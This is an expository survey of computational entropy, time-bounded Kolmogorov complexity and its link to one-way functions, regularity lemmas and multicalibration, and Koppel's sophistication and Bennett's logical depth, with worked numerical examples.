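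Yao entropy is based on compression. X has Yao entropy of at least k if no fast compressor and decompressor can reduce X to ℓ bits and recover it with probability greater than 2^(ℓ−k) plus a negligible term. If X has true min-entropy k, this bound holds for any decompressor, fast or slow, because a decompressor can produce at most 2^ℓ strings from ℓ bits and each string has probability at most 2^(−k).

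A good generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, so its Shannon entropy and min-entropy are at most 128 bits, and exactly 128 if no two seeds give the same output. Its HILL entropy is 1,000 bits, because no fast test can distinguish its output from uniform 1,000-bit strings, and its Yao entropy is also 1,000 bits. With a seed of fixed length, the HILL and Yao figures hold only up to a given test size and advantage. For example, a test that tries 2⁶⁰ seeds will recognize about one output in 2⁶⁸.

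High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy. Compressing a string, decompressing it and checking the result is a fast test, so a compressor that worked on X but not on Y could be used to tell them apart.

High Yao entropy may not imply high HILL entropy when the observer has side information. Let X be random, let f be a one-to-one one-way function, and let everyone see Z = f(X). A test can apply f to any candidate for X and compare the result with Z. Only X passes, so X has essentially no HILL entropy given Z. But X is hard to compress. Guessing the ℓ compressed bits at random and running the decompressor would invert f with probability 2^(−ℓ) times the decompressor's success rate. If no fast algorithm inverts f with probability above 2^(−40), then the success rate is at most 2^(ℓ−40), and X has at least 40 bits of Yao entropy given Z. *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (2020)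 notes earlier separations of this conditional kind, and lists as a question of interest whether Yao entropy implies HILL entropy without side information.

### Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

For individual strings, the natural step is to put a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity. For a time limit t and a fixed universal computer U,

Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that makes U print x within t(|x|) steps,

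where |x| is the length of x. For every string, K(x) is at most Kᵗ(x), which is at most |x| plus a constant c, since a program can contain the string itself.

Like the 10,000 encrypted ones, a generator's output still counts as simple under such a limit, which covers running the program but not finding it. Every output of the 128-bit generator has a Kᵗ of at most 128 bits plus a constant. (The time-bounded entropy of Finzi and colleagues, by contrast, is close to the full length of the output.)

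For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a 1993 result by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails when programs must run quickly, if one-way functions exist. If y = f(x) for a one-to-one one-way function f, describing y given x takes a constant number of bits. But no very short, fast program can print a typical x given y, because trying all such programs would then be a fast way to invert f.

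Unlike K, Kᵗ is computable. One can run every program of up to |x| + c bits for t steps and keep the shortest that prints x, but this takes exponential time. Liu and Pass recount that Soviet researchers studied the problem from the 1960s as one that might require brute-force search. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time program can compute Kᵗ for every string. Such a program could distinguish the generator's outputs, whose Kᵗ is about 128 bits, from random 1,000-bit strings, whose Kᵗ is almost always above 980 bits.

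### The theorem of Liu and Pass

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every randomized polynomial-time program gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings x, for all sufficiently large n. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0.

The word "mildly" is needed because most strings are patternless. A program that always answers n is within d·log₂ n bits of the correct value on at least a fraction 1 − 1/nᵈ of n-bit strings. Liu and Pass show that if Kᵗ is hard to compute exactly, it is also hard to approximate within any such margin on slightly more strings than this program does.

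The construction of a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ uses a function f that takes a length ℓ and a string of n + c bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting f on (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t steps. Anyone who could do that could compute Kᵗ(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeds.

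An inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, whereas Kᵗ must be hard on typical random strings, so the proof must compare the two distributions. A uniformly random n-bit string equals z with probability 2^(−n). Because z has a program of at most n + c bits, f outputs z, paired with its correct program length, with a probability smaller than that by at most a factor of order n. An inverter that rarely fails on outputs of f therefore rarely fails on random strings either. This yields a function that is hard to invert on a modest fraction of its outputs, and an older theorem of Yao's converts it into a one-way function.

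The other direction starts from a generator. A program that computed Kᵗ correctly on every string would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, as above. But a program that errs on a small fraction of strings could be wrong on every output, since the outputs make up only one in 2⁸⁷² of the 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits, of order log n, and whose output loses at most about log n bits of the seed's entropy. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that a program with few errors must be right on many of them. From an arbitrary one-way function, they obtain such a generator only for seeds in a certain subset, but they show that this is enough for the proof.

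### Telling pattern from noise in general

Computing Kᵗ is a general way to tell pattern from noise, because a string has a pattern that a fast program can use exactly when its Kᵗ is well below its length. If no one-way functions existed, a fast program could compute Kᵗ for nearly all random strings, at least at infinitely many lengths. Liu and Pass add that it could also output the shortest fast program that produces the string.

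Random strings are a poor model of data because hardly any of them contain a pattern. Two other equivalences cover data from any "fast source", meaning one that a fast program can imitate. Liu and Pass cite a 1990 result of Impagliazzo and Levin that one-way functions exist if and only if there is a fast source that no fast program can extrapolate. Extrapolating means reading the start of a string from the source and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some fast source, no fast program can typically compress strings to nearly their Kolmogorov complexity, even if decompression is allowed to be slow. So without one-way functions, a bounded observer could compress typical data from any fast source almost as well as an unlimited one.

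Goldberg and colleagues explain why, if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn every rule that can be computed quickly. One-way functions can be used to build keyed rules whose labels no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If an efficient learner could study examples labeled by such a rule and then predict new labels slightly better than chance, checking its predictions would distinguish the labels from coin tosses, which is a contradiction. They point out that this is consistent with the success of machine learning, because the result concerns learning arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, and practical algorithms are not guaranteed to do that.

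Later work has tried to replace average-case hardness with worst-case hardness, where every fast program fails on at least some input. Some researchers hope to prove that computing Kᵗ is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. If worst-case hardness of Kᵗ were enough to give one-way functions, such a proof would base cryptography on little more than the assumption that P differs from NP. *Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass, 2025) came close. It considers the problem of telling strings that no fast program shortens from strings that one shortens by only a few bits, which for 1,000-bit strings means at least two and less than ten. It shows that one-way functions exist exactly when this problem is hard in the worst case, but the proof needs either a nonstandard version of Kᵗ or a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. Later that year, *One-way Functions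 and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, also by Liu and Pass, proved the same without any assumption when the programs that shorten the strings may toss coins. For ordinary Kᵗ, the result now needs only a standard assumption. It is still open whether one-way functions follow from worst-case hardness of the full problem, which also includes strings with larger savings.

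Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, assume that it is worst-case hard to tell strings with low Kᵗ from strings with much higher Kᵗ, even for programs with extra built-in advice. With a further assumption about removing randomness, they derive a generator whose output passes for noise when the seed comes from a particular distribution. This is weaker than an ordinary pseudorandom generator because that distribution may be impossible to sample quickly. In the quantum setting, the preprint *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) claims that one-way puzzles, a quantum relative of one-way functions, exist exactly when a quantum version of Kᵗ is hard to measure on average.

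### Are cryptographic functions contrived?

One may object that these hidden patterns are artificial, because cryptographers design ciphers to defeat observers and nobody designed photographs or English text that way. The theorem of Liu and Pass partly answers this objection, since Kᵗ is a natural quantity that researchers studied long before anyone connected it to ciphers. The theorem does not show that any particular dataset outside cryptography contains a pattern that every polynomial-time observer misses.

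The objection is weaker for observers with smaller budgets. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have built schemes around gaps much narrower than the one between polynomial and exponential time, and cite Ralph Merkle's 1978 work for quadratic time. In Merkle's scheme, a sender publishes N puzzles, each of which takes about N steps to solve and contains a secret key and a label. The receiver solves one at random and announces its label, so both sides share a key. An eavesdropper does not know which puzzle contains that label and has to solve about half of them, which takes about N²/2 steps. With a million puzzles, the receiver needs about a million steps and the eavesdropper about 500 billion. An eavesdropper with a larger polynomial budget could solve them all.

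For observers with limited depth, pseudorandomness can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a string consists of n random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Håstad showed in the 1980s that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can predict the last bit only barely better than chance. By the hybrid argument, these circuits cannot tell the string from n + 1 random bits. A program that reads the bits in order and keeps a running exclusive-or can detect the pattern with one bit of memory. When some of the answers are wrong, parities are thought to be hard to learn even for polynomial-time learners.

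Finzi and colleagues suggest that limits on depth may matter for neural networks, whose depth is fixed unless they write out intermediate steps, as language models do in a chain of thought. Håstad's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because their units compute weighted sums, and two layers of such units can compute the exclusive-or. Goldberg and colleagues describe circuits of weighted-majority gates as a discrete analogue of neural networks. They report that no one has yet found an explicit function that such circuits cannot compute with two layers and polynomially many gates.

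## Splitting data into a simple part and a part that passes for noise

To a fast observer, most data are a mixture of pattern, as in a string of 10,000 ones, and noise, as in the output of a pseudorandom generator. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved that, for any collection of tests, every bounded function is the sum of a simple part, which combines a few of the tests, and a remainder that none of the tests can distinguish from noise, up to a chosen tolerance. Complexity theorists call this a regularity lemma, after Endre Szemerédi's theorem that every large, dense graph splits into a few parts between which the edges look random.

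### The regularity lemma and its proof

Let g be a function that maps each input x to a number between −1 and 1. For example, if inputs are labeled +1 or −1, g(x) can be the average label at x, which is 0 where the label is a fair coin toss. A test f also maps each input to a number between −1 and 1. Its correlation with a function r is the average of f(x)r(x) over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. If both functions take only the values +1 and −1, their correlation is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree half the time.

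For any class F of tests and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a function h, also with values between −1 and 1, such that every f in F satisfies

|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

and h combines at most 1/ε² members of F. This number does not depend on how complex g is or on how many inputs there are.

One of the two proofs by Trevisan and colleagues resembles boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many weak predictors. For convenience, let F contain −f whenever it contains f.

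1. Start with h = 0.
2. Look for a test f in F whose correlation with the remainder g − h is above ε.
3. If there is one, add εf to h and go back to step 2. If there is none, stop.

Once the procedure stops, h satisfies the condition. It has to stop because of the squared error E[(g − h)²], which is at most 1 at the start. Adding εf lowers it by

2ε·E[f(g − h)] − ε²·E[f²].

The correlation E[f(g − h)] is above ε and f² is at most 1, so each addition reduces the squared error by more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². The error can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/ε² additions, which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

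This version has a flaw, because a hundred additions of 0.1 can take h up to 10. Trevisan and colleagues therefore keep a running sum s and let h be s clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Where s is far above 1, subtracting 0.1 from it leaves h unchanged, so the squared error may stay the same for a while. To account for the overshoot, they add 2E[(h − s)(g − h)] to the squared error. This term is never negative, since wherever s exceeds 1, h is 1 and both factors are zero or less. They show that the total still starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least ε² per addition, so the same limit holds.

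### A worked example

Let a and b be two fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1. The label equals a when b = 1 and is a fresh coin toss when b = −1, so g = a/2 + ab/2. The tests are a, −a, b and −b, and ε is 0.1.

At the start, a has a correlation of 0.5 with g, and b has none. Each addition of 0.1a lowers a's correlation by 0.1, so after four additions it is 0.1 and the procedure stops with h = 0.4a. The squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.41, 0.34, 0.29 and then 0.26. If F also contains the product ab, which is the exclusive-or of the two bits in this notation, the procedure makes four more additions and the error drops to 0.02.

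| a | b | g | h from a and b | Remainder | h with the product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

An observer with the smaller set of tests sees the label as leaning toward a, with the rest as noise. An observer who can also test the product finds that whether a matters depends on b. The data are the same in both cases, but the richer F moves a term that accounts for about half of the original squared error from the remainder into the pattern.

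A richer F does not always have this effect. If g is +1 or −1 at random on each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs and F contains all small circuits, then almost certainly no test in F correlates noticeably with g. The procedure then stops at h = 0, and all of g counts as noise.

### A large stand-in for a sparse set

The dense model theorem, which comes from number theory, is one application of the split. Suppose R is a tiny but pseudorandom subset of a large set X, and D makes up a fraction δ of R. The theorem provides a model M that makes up a fraction of about δ of the whole of X, and that no test in F can distinguish from D. (Strictly, M is a probability distribution.)

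For example, suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits and keeps the seed's first bit as the first bit of its output. Let R be the set of all its outputs and D the set of those that begin with 0. If no two seeds give the same output, D is half of R but only one in 2⁸⁷³ of all 1,000-bit strings. The set of all 1,000-bit strings that begin with 0 can serve as M, because a fast test that distinguished M from D would break the generator.

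M is usually harder to guess, but it can be constructed with the regularity lemma. Let g be 1 on D and 0 on the rest of R, and apply the lemma with inputs from R. The resulting h combines only a few tests, and even such combinations can't reliably distinguish R from random, so h has nearly the same average over X as over R, about δ. Weighting every x in X by h(x) gives the distribution M. The tolerance worsens from ε to the order of ε/δ.

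Ben Green and Terence Tao used a theorem of this kind to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Primes become rarer among larger integers, so results about dense sets of integers apply to a dense model of the primes but not to the primes directly. In the original proof, the complexity of the model was exponential in 1/ε. Trevisan and colleagues reduced it to polynomial.

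### Passing the tests without predicting anything

A function h that passes every test in F may still be a poor predictor. Let u, v and w be three fair coin tosses with values ±1, let the label be u, and let the only tests be the majority of the three and its negative. The majority agrees with u 75% of the time, and with v equally often, so h = v passes the tests exactly even though v is independent of the label. The boosting procedure would return 0.4 times the majority, whose sign matches the label 75% of the time, but the lemma's condition allows either function.

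For labels of ±1, Trevisan and colleagues prove that every test in F has an average error of at least half that of h, minus ε/2. So if h is no better than a coin toss, a test in F can be right on at most about 75% of inputs, and the majority reaches that limit.

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum found the same weakness in their work on algorithmic fairness. They wanted predictors that treat many overlapping groups of people fairly. Here x is a person, g(x) is the probability that x will, for example, repay a loan, and each test in F checks whether x belongs to a particular group. A predictor is multiaccurate if its errors nearly average out within every group. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) that this is exactly the condition in the regularity lemma.

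Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors introduced in the same work, requires the errors to average out separately among the inputs that get the same prediction. In the worked example, h = 0.4a passes the tests a and b but is not multicalibrated, because among the inputs with a = 1, where h is always 0.4, b has a correlation of 0.5 with the remainder. A multicalibrated predictor has to give different values for b = 1 and b = −1, so it captures the effect of b even though the product ab is not among the tests.

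A multicalibrated predictor divides the inputs into about 1/ε pieces. On every piece that is not too small, no test in F can distinguish g from a coin with a fixed bias. The pattern is the division into pieces and the bias on each. For graphs, *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) finds that multiaccuracy corresponds to a weak form of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, and a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to the full lemma.

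*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) treats these conditions as levels of one game. A test takes a person's data and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn from the predictor's probabilities, and outputs a guess at which it is. At the lowest level, the test has no access to the predictor, and the condition is multiaccuracy. At the next level, the test also receives the prediction for that person, and the condition is multicalibration. At higher levels, the test may query the predictor on other people or read its code.

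### Recent results on the cost

Multicalibration is hard to achieve, and recent work has looked for conditions that are easier to meet. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues studied predictors that are multiaccurate and also calibrated over the whole population, so that among all people with a prediction of 70%, about 70% have the outcome. In the majority example, h = v is not calibrated, because the average label where v = 1 is 0, and calibration would require it to be 1. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a predictor is exactly multiaccurate and calibrated, the sign of its prediction (on the ±1 scale) correlates with the labels at least as well as the best test in F does.

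They also apply this condition to Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. If every fast program gets g wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then on some set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs, g looks like a coin toss to every test in F. The proof needs the assumption to cover programs that combine many tests, on the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) with multicalibration and 1/(ε²δ²) with this condition. At ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁸ tests compared with 10⁴.

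A multicalibrated predictor also takes more data to learn than a calibrated one. Plain calibration needs about 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million examples instead of 10,000. The result assumes that the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, about 1/ε² examples are enough.

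These figures exclude the time needed to find h. Step 2 of the boosting procedure searches all of F for a test that correlates with the remainder. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan note that learning h from examples can be computationally hard even when g belongs to F. The lemma therefore does not show whether a bounded observer can find its own best split.

Another drawback is that h is larger than the tests it has to pass. If F consists of all circuits with up to s gates, h has on the order of s/ε² gates. Trevisan and colleagues show that, in general, h cannot be smaller than the tests. For any s, there is a somewhat more complex function g with which no circuit of size s correlates by more than 0.1. If h has size s, then g itself is a test that distinguishes g from h, because its correlation is 1 with g and at most 0.1 with h.

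This argument chooses g after fixing s. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) instead let s depend on g, and the regularity lemma then gives a much stronger result. For any g with values 0 and 1, there is a size s and an h of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰. One way to prove this is to let F grow during the boosting procedure, so that it always includes tests far larger than the current h. Every addition still lowers the squared error by more than ε², so the procedure stops after at most 1/ε² additions however fast F grows. For inputs of n bits and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala bound s by n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, which is polynomial in n but too large to be of practical use.

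They also cite a 2024 result with a similar explanation. For all but a bounded number of sizes, the neural network with the lowest squared loss among networks of its size is automatically multicalibrated. The result applies to this best network, which training may not find.

### Is h "the" structure in the data?

Even for a fixed F, h can depend on the order in which the procedure adds tests. Suppose the tests in the worked example are a and c, where c equals a except that c = 1 when a = b = −1. Both have a correlation of 0.5 with g. If the procedure adds a for as long as it can and then turns to c, it ends with 0.4a + 0.2c. In the opposite order it ends with 0.2a + 0.4c. The two functions agree on every input except a = b = −1, where the first gives −0.2 and the second 0.2. If the label were loan repayment, one function would predict that an applicant with those values repays and the other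 that they don't, yet both would pass every test in F.

The correlations of these functions with each test agree to within 2ε. Casacuberta and colleagues note that all predictors h that pass every test exactly have the same projection onto the tests, meaning the same best approximation by a weighted sum of tests. In this example the projection is (a + c)/3. In the majority example, the label u and the useless predictor v both have the projection 0.5 times the majority, so the projection can leave out most of what distinguishes a good predictor from a bad one.

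Two valid functions h and h′ must be close if F contains the test d = (h − h′)/2. The correlation of d with each of g − h and g − h′ is at most ε, so its correlation with h − h′ is at most 2ε. That correlation is half the mean squared difference between h and h′, so the mean squared difference is at most 4ε. Large disagreements are possible only when F does not contain d, as in the majority example, where v is not a test.

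An h that passes tests much larger than itself is therefore nearly unique. Dwork and Tankala's theorem provides a size s at which the tests include the difference of any two circuits of size s, so for small ε all valid circuits of that size nearly agree. For particular functions, a well-chosen small F can have the same effect. The lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses a family of groups for which every multicalibrated predictor must nearly reproduce g. But multicalibration generally allows much coarser predictors. If the only group is the whole population, a predictor that gives everyone the population average is multicalibrated, and so is g.

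Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, give a reason to look for structure in a partition of the inputs instead of in any particular h. They show that a small circuit can check a property of an unknown yes-or-no function from a constant number of labeled random examples exactly when, up to a small tolerance, the property depends only on the function's average over each part of some partition. The partition must have a bounded number of parts, and a small circuit must be able to assign inputs to them. Different properties may need different partitions, so the result does not single out one partition for all of them.

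For most choices of F, then, more than one function passes the tests, so calling h "the" structure is too strong. Choosing one requires a further criterion, such as the length of its description. A two-part code minimizes the sum of that length and the length of the data given the function.

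## Sophistication and logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity cannot measure pattern, because it is highest for patternless strings, which have no description shorter than themselves. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, objected that this makes a random sequence more complex than a tree, a human being or the sequence of prime numbers. Two measures published in 1988 are meant to capture pattern better, and both are low for a string of ones and for a string of coin tosses. Moshe Koppel's sophistication is the length of the part of a description that specifies the pattern. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time it takes to compute the string from a short description.

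### Two-part codes

A two-part code for a string x first describes a finite set S that contains x, called the model, and then gives the position of x in a list of S. Describing S takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists the elements of S and halts. Giving the position takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of elements. The two parts together form a program for x, so their total length is at least K(x), up to an error that grows at most logarithmically with the length of x.

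*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) uses a biased coin to explain the choice of model. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and 10,000 tosses give exactly 9,000 heads. The observer knows the length of the string, and the table omits the fixed number of bits needed to write the programs.

| Model S | Bits for S | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
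| All 10,000-bit strings | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All strings with 9,000 heads | 14 | 4,684 | 4,698 |
| Only x | about 4,698 | 0 | about 4,698 |

The first model leaves out the bias, which makes the total description over 5,000 bits longer than necessary. The third gives a total as short as the second's, but it includes every accidental detail of this run of tosses as part of the pattern. The second is by far the smallest model with a near-minimal total.

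### Sophistication

Sophistication is the size of that smallest model. With a tolerance of c bits,

soph_c(x) = the least K(S) over sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

Koppel's definition used programs that halt on every input instead of sets, but the results differ only by logarithmic terms. The biased tosses have a sophistication of at most about 14 bits. The set of all strings suffices for fair tosses, and the set that contains only x suffices for 10,000 ones, so both have a sophistication near zero.

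Mota, Aaronson and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication as randomness deficiency*, introduced a simpler variant, naive sophistication, which asks only that x be a typical member of S:

nsoph_c(x) = the least K(S) over sets S that contain x and satisfy K(x|S) ≥ log₂|S| − c.

Here K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S as input. Given S, a typical member has no description more than c bits shorter than its position in a list of S. For c = 10, all but about one in a thousand members of any set are typical. The string of 10,000 ones is not typical in the set of all strings of that length, because a few bits are enough to specify it.

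Any S that meets the first condition also meets the second. Since K(x) is at most K(S) + K(x|S), the first condition gives log₂|S| ≤ K(x) − K(S) + c ≤ K(x|S) + c. But a set can meet the second without meeting the first. Semenov and colleagues give the example of a set S that contains just two unrelated random strings, x and y. Then x is typical in S, since picking it out takes 1 bit, but for 10,000-bit strings K(S) is about 20,000, so the two-part code is about 10,000 bits too long. Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that in such a case some other set, hardly more complex than S, always meets both conditions. The two versions of sophistication are therefore equal up to logarithmic terms.

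The program that lists S must halt. Otherwise, S could be the set of all strings whose complexity is at most K(x). A program can list these strings by running every program of at most K(x) bits in parallel, but it can't determine when the list is complete. Specifying this set takes about 14 bits for a 10,000-bit string, and x is typical in it, so every string would have sophistication near zero.

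An obvious pattern does not make a string sophisticated. If x is a random 1,000-bit block repeated ten times, a fixed short program lists all strings of this kind, and another 1,000 bits identify x.

### The structure function

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed to describe a string by a whole curve. For each model size k, the structure function gives the smallest set that a model of that size can narrow x down to:

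H_k(x) = the least log₂|S| over sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set, so the curve H_k(x) falls by at least one bit for each bit added to k. It can't fall below K(x) − k, because k + H_k(x) is the length of a two-part code for x, which can't be shorter than K(x). Once the curve reaches the line K(x) − k, it follows that line down to zero. The sophistication of x is the k at which the curve first reaches the line.

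| 10,000-bit string | K(x) | H at k = 100 | H at k = 1,000 | H at k = 3,000 | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| Fair coin tosses | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,000 | 7,000 | near 0 |
| Biased coin tosses | 4,698 | 4,598 | 3,698 | 1,698 | at most 14 |
| A sophisticated string | 5,000 | 9,900 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

For the last string, a model of fewer than 3,000 bits can do no better than copy the first k bits of x and leave the rest open, as for coin tosses. At 3,000 bits a much better model becomes available, and the total length of the code drops from 10,000 to 5,000. Strings like this exist by a theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi, cited in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013), which says that for any such curve with a short description, some string comes close to it.

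### Logical depth

Bennett wanted to distinguish trivial objects, such as a gas or a perfect crystal, from objects that contain evidence of a long history, such as a human body. He treated the shortest program for x as the most plausible account of how x arose and first considered defining the depth of x as that program's running time. This is unstable. If the shortest program runs for a billion years and a program two bits longer finishes at once, two bits decide whether x is deep. He therefore added a significance level s:

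depth_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + s bits.

A program with s extra bits is 2ˢ times less likely to be produced by random coin tosses. Any fast explanation of a string that is deep at level 40 is therefore at least a trillion times less probable than the best slow one. Bennett's final version of the definition gives nearly the same values, but requires instead that the program itself be compressible by at most s bits.

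A string of ones is shallow, because a short loop prints it in about as many steps as it has bits. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out.

Computational depth expresses the same idea in bits. For a time limit t, it is the difference between time-bounded and ordinary Kolmogorov complexity,

Dᵗ(x) = Kᵗ(x) − K(x),

or how many bits the limit adds to the shortest description. The two definitions match exactly: x has a depth of more than t steps at level s if and only if Dᵗ(x) is greater than s.

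Deep strings exist for every computable time limit, by an argument that Semenov and colleagues trace to a remark Kolmogorov made in 1965. Let x be the alphabetically first 10,000-bit string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits prints within 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps. Such a string must exist, because some 10,000-bit strings have no shorter program. An unlimited observer can find x by running all the shorter programs for that many steps, so K(x) is only the 14 bits for the length plus a constant. With the time limit, the complexity is at least 10,000 bits. The computational depth is therefore nearly 10,000 bits, but the sophistication is close to zero because it cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant.

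### The halting probability and the halting sequence

Two strings that carry the same information can have very different depths. The halting sequence records, for each program in order, a 1 if it eventually halts and a 0 if it runs forever. The part that covers all programs shorter than n bits has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, yet its complexity is only about n. Given the number of these programs that halt, one can compute every entry by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, but this requires waiting for the slowest one that halts. Bennett showed that for any computable time limit and any significance level, all but finitely many initial segments of the halting sequence are deeper than the limit.

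The halting probability, Ω, is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin tosses supply its program. (Programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another.) Its first n binary digits are enough to answer the same questions. To answer them, one runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) for each one that halts. When the sum reaches the number given by those n digits, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, since it would push the sum above Ω. The digits of Ω are also incompressible, so a program that copies them out is nearly as short as any other, which makes Ω as shallow as a run of coin tosses. Ω contains only what is needed to start the long computation, whose results are in the halting sequence.

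Bennett also proved that depth is hard to produce quickly, a result called the slow-growth law. Take a string x and two significance levels s₁ < s₂, and run a program written by coin tosses on x. There is a probability of at most about 2^(−(s₂ − s₁)) that the output's depth at level s₂ exceeds the depth of x at level s₁ plus the program's running time. If the levels are 30 bits apart, that bound is one in a billion, up to a constant factor. In Bennett's view, a DNA sequence found in nature is therefore most probably the product of a very long evolution.

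*Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) contains a similar theorem about models. If x is typical in some set that takes α bits to describe, and an m-bit program that halts on every input turns x into y, then y is nearly typical in a set that takes about α + m bits to describe. A short program of this kind therefore cannot turn an unsophisticated string into a sophisticated one, however long it runs.

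### High sophistication means enormous depth

The string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits prints within 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is very deep by everyday standards and not sophisticated at all. The two measures agree only when depth is expressed on a far larger scale. Let B(k) be the longest time that any program of at most k bits runs before it halts. B is a version of the Busy Beaver function and grows faster than every computable function, because anyone who could compute an upper bound on B(k) could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps. Antunes and colleagues convert depth to this scale by replacing a running time t with the smallest k for which B(k) is at least t. They prove that the converted depth of x equals its sophistication, up to changes of order log|x| in the values and in the tolerance.

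For one half of the proof, suppose a near-shortest code for x consists of a program p that halts on every input and a data string d. A program only slightly longer than p can run p on every input of the same length as d, which takes at least as long as running p on d. The depth of x on the Busy Beaver scale is therefore at most about the length of p. For the other half, *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) credits Bennett with the main observation that if an incompressible program prints x within B(k) steps, x is typical in some set that takes about k bits to describe.

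A string with a sophistication of 3,000 bits is thus about B(3,000) steps deep. Semenov and colleagues state the connection for the whole curve. Up to logarithmic terms, the computational depth of x with the time limit B(k) equals k + H_k(x) − K(x), which is how much longer the best code with a k-bit model is than the shortest program for x. For the sophisticated string in the table, any program that finishes within B(2,900) steps needs about 10,000 bits, twice as many as the shortest program, so no observer with a realistic budget could distinguish the string from coin tosses by compressing it.

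### Objections

Finzi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove that a specific string is highly sophisticated. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that every formal system of mathematics has a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular x. His argument is almost the same as the one for the uncomputability of K, except that the program searches through proofs instead of strings. A sophistication above L would require a K of nearly L or more, so the limit applies to sophistication too. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. People still find K useful despite this limit, and an observer can approximate it from above. Sophistication is harder to approximate, because the observer has to optimize the model and the description of x within it at the same time, and the condition in the definition refers to K(x), which is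 unknown.

Small changes in the tolerance can also change the value greatly. Suppose a 10,000-bit string has a K of 9,980. At a tolerance of 20 bits, the set of all strings of that length qualifies as a model, and the sophistication is near zero. At 19 bits that set no longer qualifies, and for some strings the next best model takes nearly 10,000 bits to describe. Antunes and colleagues prove that even when the tolerance rises only from c to c plus a multiple of log c, the sophistication of some strings falls by three quarters of their length. One answer is to treat the whole curve of sophistication against tolerance as the measure. Another is coarse sophistication, the least value of c + soph_c(x) over all c, which penalizes a large tolerance. For the 10,000-bit string, it is at most about 20. It never exceeds about half the length n of a string, because the set that contains only x gives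 a value of about K(x), the set of all strings of length n gives about n − K(x), and the smaller of these is at most n/2.

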